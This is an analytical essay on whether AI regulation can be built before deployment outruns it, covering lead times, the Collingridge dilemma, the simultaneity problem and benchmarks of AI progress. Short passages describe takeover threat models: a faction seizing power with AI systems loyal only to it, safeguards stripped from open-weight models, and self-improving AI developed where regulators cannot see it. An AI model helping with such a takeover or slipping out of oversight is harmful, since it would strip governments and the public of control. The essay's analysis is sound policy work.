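# Can AI Regulation Be Built in Time? Governance Lead Times and the Pace of Deployment

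## What would it mean for regulation to arrive in time?

AI regulation consists of the laws, binding rules and public institutions that governments use to set conditions on how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Some of it covers narrow tools, such as software that sorts job applications. Much of the recent argument is about general-purpose models, which write text and computer code and answer questions in many fields, and especially about frontier models, the most capable of them at a given time. Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether by releasing it to the public, selling it to firms or using it inside the company that built it. Internal deployment often begins before anyone outside the company has seen the model, and the company may use the model to help build the next one.

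AI law takes years to pass and longer to take full effect. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reports that the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass. Liu (2026) reports in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that the Act applies in general from August 2026, but its main duties for "high-risk" systems start in December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. Whether those dates are too late depends on what high-risk systems will have done by then, and on how much of it anyone could still change.

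### Rules on paper and the capacity to apply them

A parliament can pass a rule that nobody is able to apply. Applying it takes regulatory capacity, which means the legal powers, staff, money, technical tools and access to information that let a public body make and enforce decisions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, divides the ability to control a technology into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support.

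A law might require developers to test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. The official applying it would need specialists to judge whether the tests measure anything useful. She would also need the results, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, points out that developers keep much information of that kind to themselves. Finally, she would need the power to order changes and the minister's support when the company complains.

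Four dates show how far any such institution has got:

- Legal mandate: the day a law or decree gives a public body authority over the matter.
- First expert staff: the day people who can assess the technology themselves start work there.
- First binding act: the day the body issues a rule, order or licensing decision that a company must obey.
- First enforcement: the day the body penalises a company, blocks a product or compels a change that the company resisted.

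They need not fall in this order. A government can hire researchers into a testing institute with no statutory powers, but they will see only the models that developers agree to show them. A body with a mandate but no experts can demand documents that it cannot understand. The date of first enforcement can be misleading, because companies may comply for years to avoid a penalty, so a regulator that has never issued a fine is not always weak. Still, until the regulator has won a contested case, nobody really knows whether its powers hold.

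This list excludes announcements. Liu, who writes about robots that run on general AI models, similarly treats a government's response as substantive when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support, and he excludes public statements and preliminary consultations. He also warns that an agency may respond quickly to every deployment it knows of and still lag badly if companies report only a small share of their deployments to it.

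### Lead time, window and last start date

Lead time is the time between the decision to build an institution or rule and the day it works in practice. The window is the period in which an intervention can still change the outcome without unacceptable downsides. The last start date is the end of the window minus the lead time. Work begun after that date arrives too late.

Suppose a government decides to create an office that will inspect frontier models before release. The statute takes 18 months, recruitment 12, the first binding rules another 12 and the first enforcement case 6, so the lead time is four years. If inspection can change outcomes at acceptable cost only until the end of 2031, the government has to decide by the end of 2027. If it decides in the middle of 2028, the office won't be working until the middle of 2032, which is six months too late, however good its inspectors are.

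In practice nobody knows the lead time or the end of the window well. If the lead time is three to five years and the window closes between the end of 2029 and the end of 2033, the last start date falls between the end of 2024 and the end of 2030. A government deciding in 2026 therefore cannot tell whether it is four years early or already two years late. The calculation also omits the delay before the decision, when somebody has to notice the problem and persuade a majority that it is one. Liu calls the first part of that delay observational lag, the time it takes for deployment and its effects to become reliably visible to public bodies.

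The words "at acceptable cost" also involve a judgement. Control usually gets steadily harder rather than becoming impossible all at once, and the window closes when a society would rather live with the harm than do what it takes to undo it. Two people who agree on every fact may therefore disagree about the year it closes.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the standard account of why the right moment to regulate is so hard to pick. Early in a technology's life, society could steer it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

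Collingridge argued that technologies become expensive to change through entrenchment, as other technologies come to rely on them. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares an entrenched technology to a train running on a track. More recent writers use the term lock-in when a technology or its owners have become too entrenched to change cheaply. Collingridge also thought some technologies were more prone to entrenchment than others. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

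Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. Since foresight will fail, he argued, a society should prefer technologies and decisions that it can correct cheaply. That means keeping several options open, favouring small units over large ones and avoiding big fixed costs where nobody knows how much a mistake would cost to repair. If he was right, governments can partly choose how long the window lasts, because keeping alternatives available gives them longer to act. Liebert and Schmidt object that a society that took his criteria seriously might end up developing no new technologies at all. They also observe that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which makes it hard to put a date on a window.

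*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often does catch up, which is more hopeful than the bleakest form of the dilemma. The United States reduced pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Estimated yearly deaths from the pollution of American coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened, so late regulation still saved many lives, though not the ones lost in the meantime. Catching up works best when the technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar, as when a new engine emits soot.

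The article counts catching up as success only where the damage is neither a sudden collapse nor irreversible, a condition that matters a good deal for AI. It also lists AI among the hardest technologies to manage, because the term covers many different capabilities whose risks depend on how people use them. The article predates today's general-purpose models, which have, if anything, made that description more accurate.

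### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. It often appears alongside the Collingridge dilemma and is easily confused with it. The dilemma arises because people learn of a technology's harms only by using it, which would trouble regulators even if the technology changed slowly. The pacing problem would remain even if everyone understood the harms perfectly, as long as writing a statute took longer than replacing a product.

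Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A rule can also be out of date even if it arrives on schedule. In their example, some rules use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need closer supervision. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a trained model do more computing each time it answers, so a threshold that measures only training may miss models it was meant to catch. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

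CFG argues from this mismatch that the window for regulating AI is closing. In all ten of its scenarios of AI's future, whatever they assume about capabilities, it sees rapid change meeting regulatory processes built for gradual change. It asks governments for more in-house technical expertise, procedures they can revise quickly, and quantitative forecasts. Yet it also worries that the AI Act may be premature and may commit the EU to a regulatory path that does not fit the way AI develops. Both worries can be sound, but together they complicate the advice to hurry. The larger weakness is that CFG never says when the window closes. Scenarios can show that a future is plausible, but nobody can work out how late regulators could start without knowing when they must finish.

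### How a window closes

Part of the difficulty in naming that date is that several different things can close a window, at different speeds.

Dependence is the most familiar way for regulatory options to close. Hospitals, banks and schools build their routines around a system, and each month of use makes its removal more disruptive. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) argues that AI becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part in some activity, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how close any sector has come. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models already underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that fixing problems after deployment is difficult because it interrupts operations.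 Dependence grows gradually, and a society can reverse it if it is willing to fund a replacement and accept the disruption. It also rules out some measures well before others. A regulator may still be able to tighten the safety standards for a system that it could no longer order off the market.

Meanwhile, the technology's owners gain political power. CFG says that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a bargaining tactic, though it cites no cases, and that AI companies might increasingly do the same. The threat is stronger the more a region depends on AI, and it matters most for places like the EU that rely on frontier models developed elsewhere. This kind of power builds slowly and can be reversed, at least while elections and courts work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that advocates of control often lose the first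 round or two, then gain ground as the harm grows and remedies get cheaper. CFG also describes a darker case, in which a small group inside a government commands AI systems built to be loyal only to that group and uses them to seize power. That could happen suddenly, and advocates of control might not get another chance.

Publishing a model's weights can, within hours, end the chance to control that model at its source. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model and alter it. Bengio and colleagues grant that open weights bring real benefits, particularly to researchers and to organisations with little money. But nobody can recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards more easily and run the model where no one is monitoring. The loss of control is permanent for that model, but a government can still set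 conditions on the next release and prepare hospitals, power grids and software for misuse of the model already published.

Money spent in advance entrenches AI more slowly, with each contract signed and each site built. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and Herrera describes a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes new capabilities possible, and the hope of productivity from those capabilities draws in more finance. Debt makes the loop harder to break, because a company must repay its lenders whatever a regulator later decides, and a new restriction then threatens lenders as well as shareholders. Collingridge noticed a similar pattern in electricity supply, which Genus and Stirling recount as his "hedging circle". Planners built power stations in case demand grew, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply,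 and the growth in demand seemed to prove the planners right. Reversing course is possible but expensive, and investors may do it without government intervention if the expected returns fail to appear.

The last way, recursive self-improvement, differs from the others because it changes the speed of everything else. It is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, in a repeating loop. CFG describes laboratories that already use their models to debug code, design experiments and tune other models, and it thinks such a loop could compress years of expected progress into months. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, possibly because AI helps with AI research. The process would probably start gradually and could then become abrupt. Much of it would happen through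 internal deployment, so a regulator who watches only public releases might see the change late. A government might still slow the loop, but developers would keep what they had already learned. In the earlier example, faster progress might bring the end of the window forward from 2031 to 2029. If the office still took four years to build, the last start date would then have been the end of 2025.

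## Why is the order of policy steps called a simultaneity problem?

The inspection office in that example took four years to build because each stage began only after the previous one had finished. Governments usually plan regulation this way, first gathering evidence about a problem, then passing a law, staffing an agency, writing detailed standards and enforcing them. This order makes sense because legislators who understand the harm can write a narrower law, an agency that knows its powers can hire the right people, and courts cannot fairly punish a company for breaking a standard that does not yet exist.

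Often companies deploy a technology first, people notice the harm, and the state regulates afterwards. Governments roughly followed this sequence with pollution from cars and coal-fired power stations. Regulating afterwards lets officials study real accidents instead of guessing at them, and it avoids burdening products that turn out to be harmless.

Both orders need time between the steps. Gathering evidence first works if the technology officials regulate still resembles the one they studied. Deploying first works if the harm shows up while it is still practical for a government to correct it. When companies replace their systems within months and customers come to depend on them within a few years, either order can fail.

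Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, gives an example from China. On 25 November 2022 the country's internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated content, which required companies to label such content and disclose it to users. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Millions of people were soon using a kind of product the regulator had not had in mind, and new rules for "generative AI" came into force on 15 August 2023. Neuillé considers the first rules obsolete almost from the start. That seems a little harsh, since people still want to know whether a picture is synthetic, and the regulator brought in a replacement in less than nine months. But he is right that regulators have to anticipate the next technology while they respond to the present one.

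A simultaneity problem arises when reforms that depend on one another must happen together because there is no time to do them in order. The term comes from the study of Eastern Europe after communism. It is not established in AI policy, though several writers on AI make parts of the same argument without using it.

### The argument applied to AI

The argument has six premises:

1. Good rules need evidence about what AI systems can do and whom they harm.
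2. Good evidence needs access to the models, to the developers' test results and to records of how people use the systems.
3. Dependable access needs legal powers, because a company that shares information voluntarily can stop.
4. Legal powers need political support.
5. Enough political support often comes only after deployment that the public can see.
6. Visible deployment also creates dependence on the systems and opposition to restricting them.

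Evidence would help win political support for regulation, but officials need legal powers to get much of that evidence, and they need political support to get those powers. Deployment can break this circle by making the risks obvious. By then, however, dependence on AI and opposition to regulation may already be making it harder for the government to act. If a government cannot complete the steps in order while it is still able to regulate, it has to start some of them before finishing the ones they depend on.

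In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that political support for AI policy will arrive together with disruption from AI. He describes a period when companies have deployed AI systems that match human workers but have not yet built superintelligent ones, which would far exceed human abilities. Only then, he argues, will politicians and the public care enough to make serious policy on superintelligence viable. But by that time the same systems may have put large numbers of office workers out of a job. Countries without access to them may feel threatened enough to strike first, and slow-moving ministries may no longer understand what they are supposed to govern. Politicians would therefore be most willing to act just when it was hardest to act well. A shock that got their attention, he warns, "might come too late to empower states with the capacity to meaningfully act".

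Leicht opposes writing detailed laws on superintelligence now because he thinks nobody knows enough to get them right. He wants governments to prepare by studying the effects on jobs, widening access to advanced AI and recruiting people who understand it. His argument is a forecast that depends on some years passing between human-level and superintelligent systems, and he says it does not fit a very rapid transition.

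Evidence, access and legal powers depend on each other less than they appear to in the list. Anyone can test a model that is on public sale, and developers have sometimes voluntarily given government researchers access. Neuillé counts it as a success that the US AI Safety Institute attracted the major companies without the power to compel anyone. Political support can also come before mass deployment, as it did for the Chinese rules of November 2022, but China's government faces no competitive elections, so its example is a poor guide to how democracies build support.

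So "needs" in these premises mostly means "is much easier with". If each step strictly required the one before it, the circle could never start. But a little voluntary access can produce some evidence, the evidence can win some support, and that support can help pass a modest law that expands access. The premises give good reason to expect a slow start, but they don't show that governments are stuck. The scholars who first wrote about simultaneity had trouble with much the same distinction.

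### Building markets and democracy at once

When communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe in 1989, the countries there had to create market economies and democracies at the same time. In 1990 the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster published an essay on their prospects titled "The Necessity and Impossibility of Simultaneous Economic and Political Reform". The German sociologist Claus Offe set out Elster's reasoning in *Capitalism by Democratic Design?* (1991) and called the difficulty "the dilemma of simultaneity".

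Elster began with two economic reforms. If a government frees prices but keeps ownership of the firms, their managers can ignore the prices and go on wasting public money. If it also privatises the firms, it gets a real market, but also mass layoffs and bankruptcies. He then considered two political reforms, civil rights and elections. Civil rights are insecure without elections, because rulers who cannot lose office have little reason to respect them, and elections tend to produce demagogues if there are no civil rights such as a free press. Elster therefore thought all four reforms were necessary, but also impossible, because if the economic reforms bring severe unemployment and inflation, voters who have just gained the power to stop them will probably use it.

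Offe added the question of borders, since several of these states were breaking up or disputing who belonged to them. Western Europe had built nation-states first, then capitalism, then democracy, over centuries. Spain, Portugal and Greece had become democracies more recently and much faster, but their borders and the ownership of their factories did not change. In Eastern Europe, Offe wrote, there was "no time for slow maturation, experience, and learning".

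Offe's main worry was that each problem might be solvable only after the others had been solved. Reformers had reason to build the market first, because democracies work largely by brokering compromises between groups with different economic interests, and communism had left few such groups. Early elections might therefore be fought over nationality, where compromise is harder. But reformers also had reason to build democracy first. The government had to decide who would get the factories, and citizens suspected that officials would take them for themselves. Only a government with a democratic mandate could expect citizens to accept its decision. Offe concluded that doing one thing at a time was sound advice, but that reformers might have equally sound reasons not to follow it.

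He noticed a further danger in settling everything at once. Normally people accept a constitution without knowing which side it will favour in later disputes. In 1990 the parties could see which rules would suit them, and in several countries the newly elected parliament was also writing the constitution. A company that helps write the first technical standard for its own product is in a similar position.

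Offe thought that the outcome would depend on people's patience, which he explained with an image from the economist Albert Hirschman. Two lanes of cars are stuck in a tunnel. When one lane starts to move, drivers in the other are relieved, because they expect their turn to come soon. If it doesn't come, they grow angry and force their way across, and then nobody moves. Rapid growth, welfare payments, strong unions and parties, or money from abroad might keep people patient for longer, but Offe doubted that Eastern Europe could count on any of them.

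Elster saw this interdependence as a trap, but some economists saw it as a reason to move quickly. David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs, who advised the Polish government, argued that restructuring state firms would work only with a functioning price system and a convertible currency. As Romani (2023) recounts, they inferred that Poland should make all these changes together.

### How the prediction turned out

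Even then, *After Leninism* argued that democracy could work in Eastern Europe and treated the warnings as versions of old arguments that people had also made about southern Europe in the 1970s. By the mid-2000s this looked like the better judgement. In *Plausible Theory, Unexpected Results*, Merkel (2008) used expert ratings from late 2005 to assess 18 countries. Seven had built stable democracies extraordinarily fast and four more were well on the way. Merkel, who had himself endorsed the dilemma in the 1990s, estimated that its predictions were right in well under half of the cases.

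Merkel blamed the theory's elegance, because Elster and Offe had reasoned about post-communist countries in general, as if the Czech Republic, Albania and Russia were starting from the same place. The countries that succeeded had well-educated populations and states that already functioned reasonably well. They also had the prospect of joining the European Union, which admitted only stable democracies with market economies. Offe had named help from abroad as one possible way out but could not see who would provide it. Merkel's explanation is persuasive but not conclusive, because he chose these factors after he knew the results. He also concedes that the EU invited only countries that had already met the preconditions, so it is hard to say how much the invitation achieved.

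Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested Elster's central mechanism in 25 post-communist countries. If Elster was right, democracies should have reformed less than autocracies, especially when high unemployment made angry voters numerous. Slantchev measured the progress of reform by inflation and by economic output compared with 1987. Democracies did better than the rest when unemployment was low. Even when it was high, they did as well on short-term reforms and better on long-term ones. He took this as support for a rival theory from the political scientist Joel Hellman, who held that the people most likely to block reform were its early winners. These were the managers of state firms, bankers, local officials and organised criminals who had profited from half-finished markets and wanted them to stay that way. Slantchev could not measure their influence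 directly, so his results are stronger evidence against the fear of voters than for Hellman's theory.

Success was also less widespread than Merkel's tone suggests. *Transitions from Postcommunism* describes the quick democratic breakthroughs, in countries such as Poland, Hungary and the Baltic states, as the exception. Bulgaria, Croatia, Romania and Slovakia failed at first and succeeded later, partly because of the EU's influence. Some of the quick successes did not last. Hungary's democracy scored 9.4 out of 10 in the ratings Merkel used, and he thought both Hungary and Poland were robust enough to keep their political quarrels from getting worse. According to *Democratic Backsliding in Poland and Hungary*, the monitoring organisation Freedom House had regarded both countries as consolidated democracies since the late 1990s but withdrew that status from Hungary in 2014.

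This does not make the original prediction correct. Elster and Offe expected voters in economic pain to wreck the reforms while they were under way, but Hungary lost its rating more than two decades after the reforms began. The decline also varied across the region. *What Eastern Europe can teach us about threats to democracy* (London School of Economics, 2024) notes that many populist governments there lacked the votes to rewrite constitutions, or met resistance from courts, protesters and opposition alliances, as in Poland in 2023. *Why Does Backsliding Depth Vary?* (Benaidja and Bakchiche, 2026) argues that constitutional design and each ruling party's legal strategy explain why democracy eroded further in Hungary than in Poland. If so, weaknesses in a constitution can matter long after the transition has been declared a success.

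For AI, the most useful lesson is that existing institutions matter a great deal. Merkel observes that reformers found it easier to convert an overbearing state than to build a working one from nothing. Similarly, a government that already has competent regulators for medicines or aviation has less to build. The counterparts to Hellman's early winners are companies that profit from a partly regulated market.

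The comparison is less encouraging in other respects. The post-communist reformers could copy existing market democracies, and the EU told many of them what to adopt and rewarded them when they did. No country has a finished system of AI regulation to copy, and no outside body offers a comparable reward. Markets and elections also stayed much the same while Poland was introducing them, whereas AI is expected to keep changing while governments work out how to regulate it.

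### What overlapping the steps would save

If a government takes its policy steps in sequence, the total lead time is the sum of the steps' lead times. If it takes them all at once, the total is roughly the lead time of the longest step, plus the time spent redoing work it did too early.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government needs 12 months to gather evidence, 24 to pass a law, 24 to staff and equip an agency, and 12 to write the standards. Done in sequence, these steps take 72 months, and the evidence is five years old when enforcement begins. If all four start at once and none has to be redone, they take 24 months.

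The government may discover at the end of those 24 months that it must start again, perhaps because the evidence contradicted the law or the agency hired people with the wrong skills. If it needs exactly one complete repeat, it finishes after 48 months, still two years sooner than working in sequence. Overlap loses its advantage only if the repeats can fail as well. If each round takes 24 months and has a probability *p* of failing, the government needs 1/(1 − *p*) rounds on average, so its average lead time is 24/(1 − *p*) months. The last column of the table assumes that the window closes after 60 months.

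| Approach | Chance that a round fails | Average lead time | Chance of finishing within 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 10% | 27 months | 99% |
| Complete overlap | 25% | 32 months | 94% |
| Complete overlap | 50% | 48 months | 75% |
| Complete overlap | 67% | 72 months | 56% |
| Complete overlap | 80% | 120 months | 36% |
| In sequence | none assumed | 72 months | 0% |

On average, then, overlapping the steps is faster than working in sequence unless more than two-thirds of rounds fail. But the average can mislead when there is a deadline. At a failure rate of 80 per cent, overlap takes 120 months on average, far longer than working in sequence. Yet it gives the government a 36 per cent chance of being ready within 60 months, while working in sequence gives it no chance. If the window stayed open for 72 months, a government working in sequence would be certain to be ready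 in time, while one that overlapped its steps with a 50 per cent failure rate would have a one in eight chance of being late. How much a government should overlap its steps therefore depends on when it thinks the window will close.

The table favors the sequence by assuming that it never needs rework. A law based on five-year-old evidence about AI might well need rewriting as soon as it took effect. The table also understates the drawbacks of working in rounds, because it counts only time and leaves out what failed rounds cost taxpayers and companies that must comply with rules the government later withdraws.

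### Steps that have to wait

The steps can't overlap completely. A regulator cannot fine a company under a law that parliament has not passed. It can draft standards early, but nobody has to obey them until it has the authority to issue them. Researchers can test a model before release, but they can't observe what millions of users do with it until it is released. However, a ministry can hire specialists, build testing tools and study the systems already on the market while parliament is still debating the law. Vaccine developers also overlapped some steps during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they built up production before their trials had finished, but they still ran the trials.

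The lead time therefore depends on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose that in the invented example the agency can begin the standards only once it has the law, and that everything else overlaps. The chain is then 24 months for the law plus 12 for the standards, a total of 36. Waiting lets the agency write the standards with the evidence in hand. Suppose also that the law is broad enough to survive changes in the technology, so that a failed standard adds only 12 months instead of forcing a completely new start. If one standard in four fails, the average lead time is 40 months, and the chance of finishing within 60 is 98 per cent. Even if half of them fail, the average is 48 months, the same as for complete overlap at that failure rate, and the chance of meeting the 60-month deadline is 88 per cent instead of 75.

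All of these figures assume that a government can redo its work as quickly as it did it the first time, which may not be true. Once a standard is in force, companies design products around it, testing firms sell services based on it, and the agency's own staff build careers on it. The standard may also keep out smaller rivals of a large developer that has already paid to comply. These are early winners in Hellman's sense, and they have reason to defend the standard even if it is bad. In the example of complete overlap, if they delay a 24-month rewrite by another 24 months, the second attempt takes effect in month 72, the same month the government would have finished if it had taken the steps one at a time.

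## How fast is AI being deployed, and which pace matters?

The 60-month window in those calculations was invented. To estimate a real one, a government has to know how fast AI is moving, and people who argue about that often measure different things. Capability is what the best models can do. Release is how often developers put new ones on the market. Internal deployment is how much developers use their own models, and adoption is how many people and firms use AI and how much of their work they hand to it. In late 2026 these four were changing at quite different speeds, so a law could be early by one measure and late by another.

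### Capability

The best-known measure of AI capability is the "time horizon", which the non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave AI models the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For the best models of early 2025 it was just under two hours, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

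Growth has since sped up. *When AI builds itself*, by the developer Anthropic, put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a harder set of tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

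The hypothetical parliament in the previous section spent 24 months on its law. Over that period, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, compared with elevenfold at the old seven-month rate.

A model with a week-long horizon can't necessarily do a week of anyone's job. METR points out that the people it timed were new to the tasks, so an employee who already knew the code would be faster. Nearly all the original tasks also had answers that a computer could check. The November tests added some that call for judgement, and the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an account from *MIT Technology Review* that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff found none of the designs useful.

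The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, finds a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. By that rule of thumb, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. The two measures agree fairly well, but both rely on tasks with checkable answers and could be wrong in the same way.

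Naam examined how AI performs on real work inside Google and OpenAI. He found that it reaches 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on Epoch's index are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's real-work figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

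His comparison is a good reason not to read the benchmarks literally, but it is weaker evidence that progress is slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate understates the gain.

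### Release

METR's public log gives a rough idea of how often new models appear. Between 19 November 2025 and 8 May 2026, METR added ten models, or one every 17 days, four of them from OpenAI. It also listed three more recent models that it had not measured. The dates are when METR measured the models, which can be well after release, and METR doesn't try to cover every model. METR says testing a model takes at least a week or two, so a government office that had to approve each one before release would need several teams working in parallel. At one model every 17 days, more than 80 would come out during the four years it took to build the office.

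The number of releases is a poor measure of how much changes with each one. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they are almost three years apart. He credits most of the progress between them to later stages of training. A regulator who watched only pretraining would have noticed very little change over that period. A large jump followed with GPT-6.2, and there is a further gap between that model and one OpenAI has not released. The figures may be imprecise, since OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

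### Internal deployment

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its engineers were each adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

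METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out whether the company's use of AI was speeding up progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that Anthropic's scores on its version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates more broadly that progress has about doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). For now AI mostly assists human researchers and does not replace them.

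Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also allows that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but that doesn't rule out other kinds of spending.

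The models behind the acceleration were not available to the public. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point in defending the redactions, writing that policymakers find it hard to get a strong sense of the pace because most research happens inside the companies (his full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

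Internal use can also grow much faster than governments can react. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI's agents are much better at some tasks than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models.

### Adoption

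Revenue is one measure of how fast people are adopting AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd added up the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold per year.

Revenue can grow like this while most people's work hardly changes, because a few customers may do most of the spending. Even among OpenAI's own researchers, the top tenth use almost ten times as much AI as the median. Counts of ChatGPT's weekly users and the US Census Bureau's survey of whether firms use AI show how widely AI is used, but not how heavily. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts the same as someone who has handed over half her job to it. Neither revenue nor these counts show how hard it would be to take AI away again, which is what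 a regulator worried about dependence would most like to know.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for expecting slow change is about adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that AI will change the world as those did, over decades, through many separate decisions by people and organisations.

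"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, each of which moves at its own speed. A better training method can improve every model within months. Somebody then has to turn the model into, say, a tool for reading hospital scans, and hospitals have to retrain staff, change their record systems and settle who is liable for mistakes. Electricity spread in much the same way. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and the large gains came only after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

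Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most damage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to lag decades behind capability in those fields because institutions, organisations and regulators all slow it down. They also distrust benchmarks as a guide to economic effects. A bar exam, for example, tests only a small part of what clients pay lawyers for. Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

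If they are right, governments have more time than the capability charts suggest. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". He advises policymakers to improve resilience (society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it) and to help AI spread. On this view, a hospital regulator can watch the first few hospitals adopt a system and write rules for it before the rest follow.

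However, some of the slowness they count on comes from regulation itself. Hospitals adopt AI cautiously partly because medical regulators and courts already exist. The argument is therefore weaker for fields with no regulator, and it would weaken everywhere if governments removed existing rules to speed up adoption. It also does not justify delay on harms that have already arrived. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or the loss of jobs to today's systems.

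### Harms that don't wait for adoption

Critics dispute that slow adoption makes AI a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, but it is not a reason to expect the gradual phase to end soon.

A more serious difficulty is that some harms need only one capable model and a few people with access to it. In early 2026 Anthropic let selected users try Claude Mythos Preview on important software. Within weeks they had found more than ten thousand serious security flaws, faster than people could repair them. A criminal with the same model could have looked for flaws to exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience is a partial answer, since repaired software is safer even if criminals have a capable model. But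 repairs have to spread through thousands of organisations, and their own theory implies that this will be slow, which would use up the time that slow adoption of AI may give governments.

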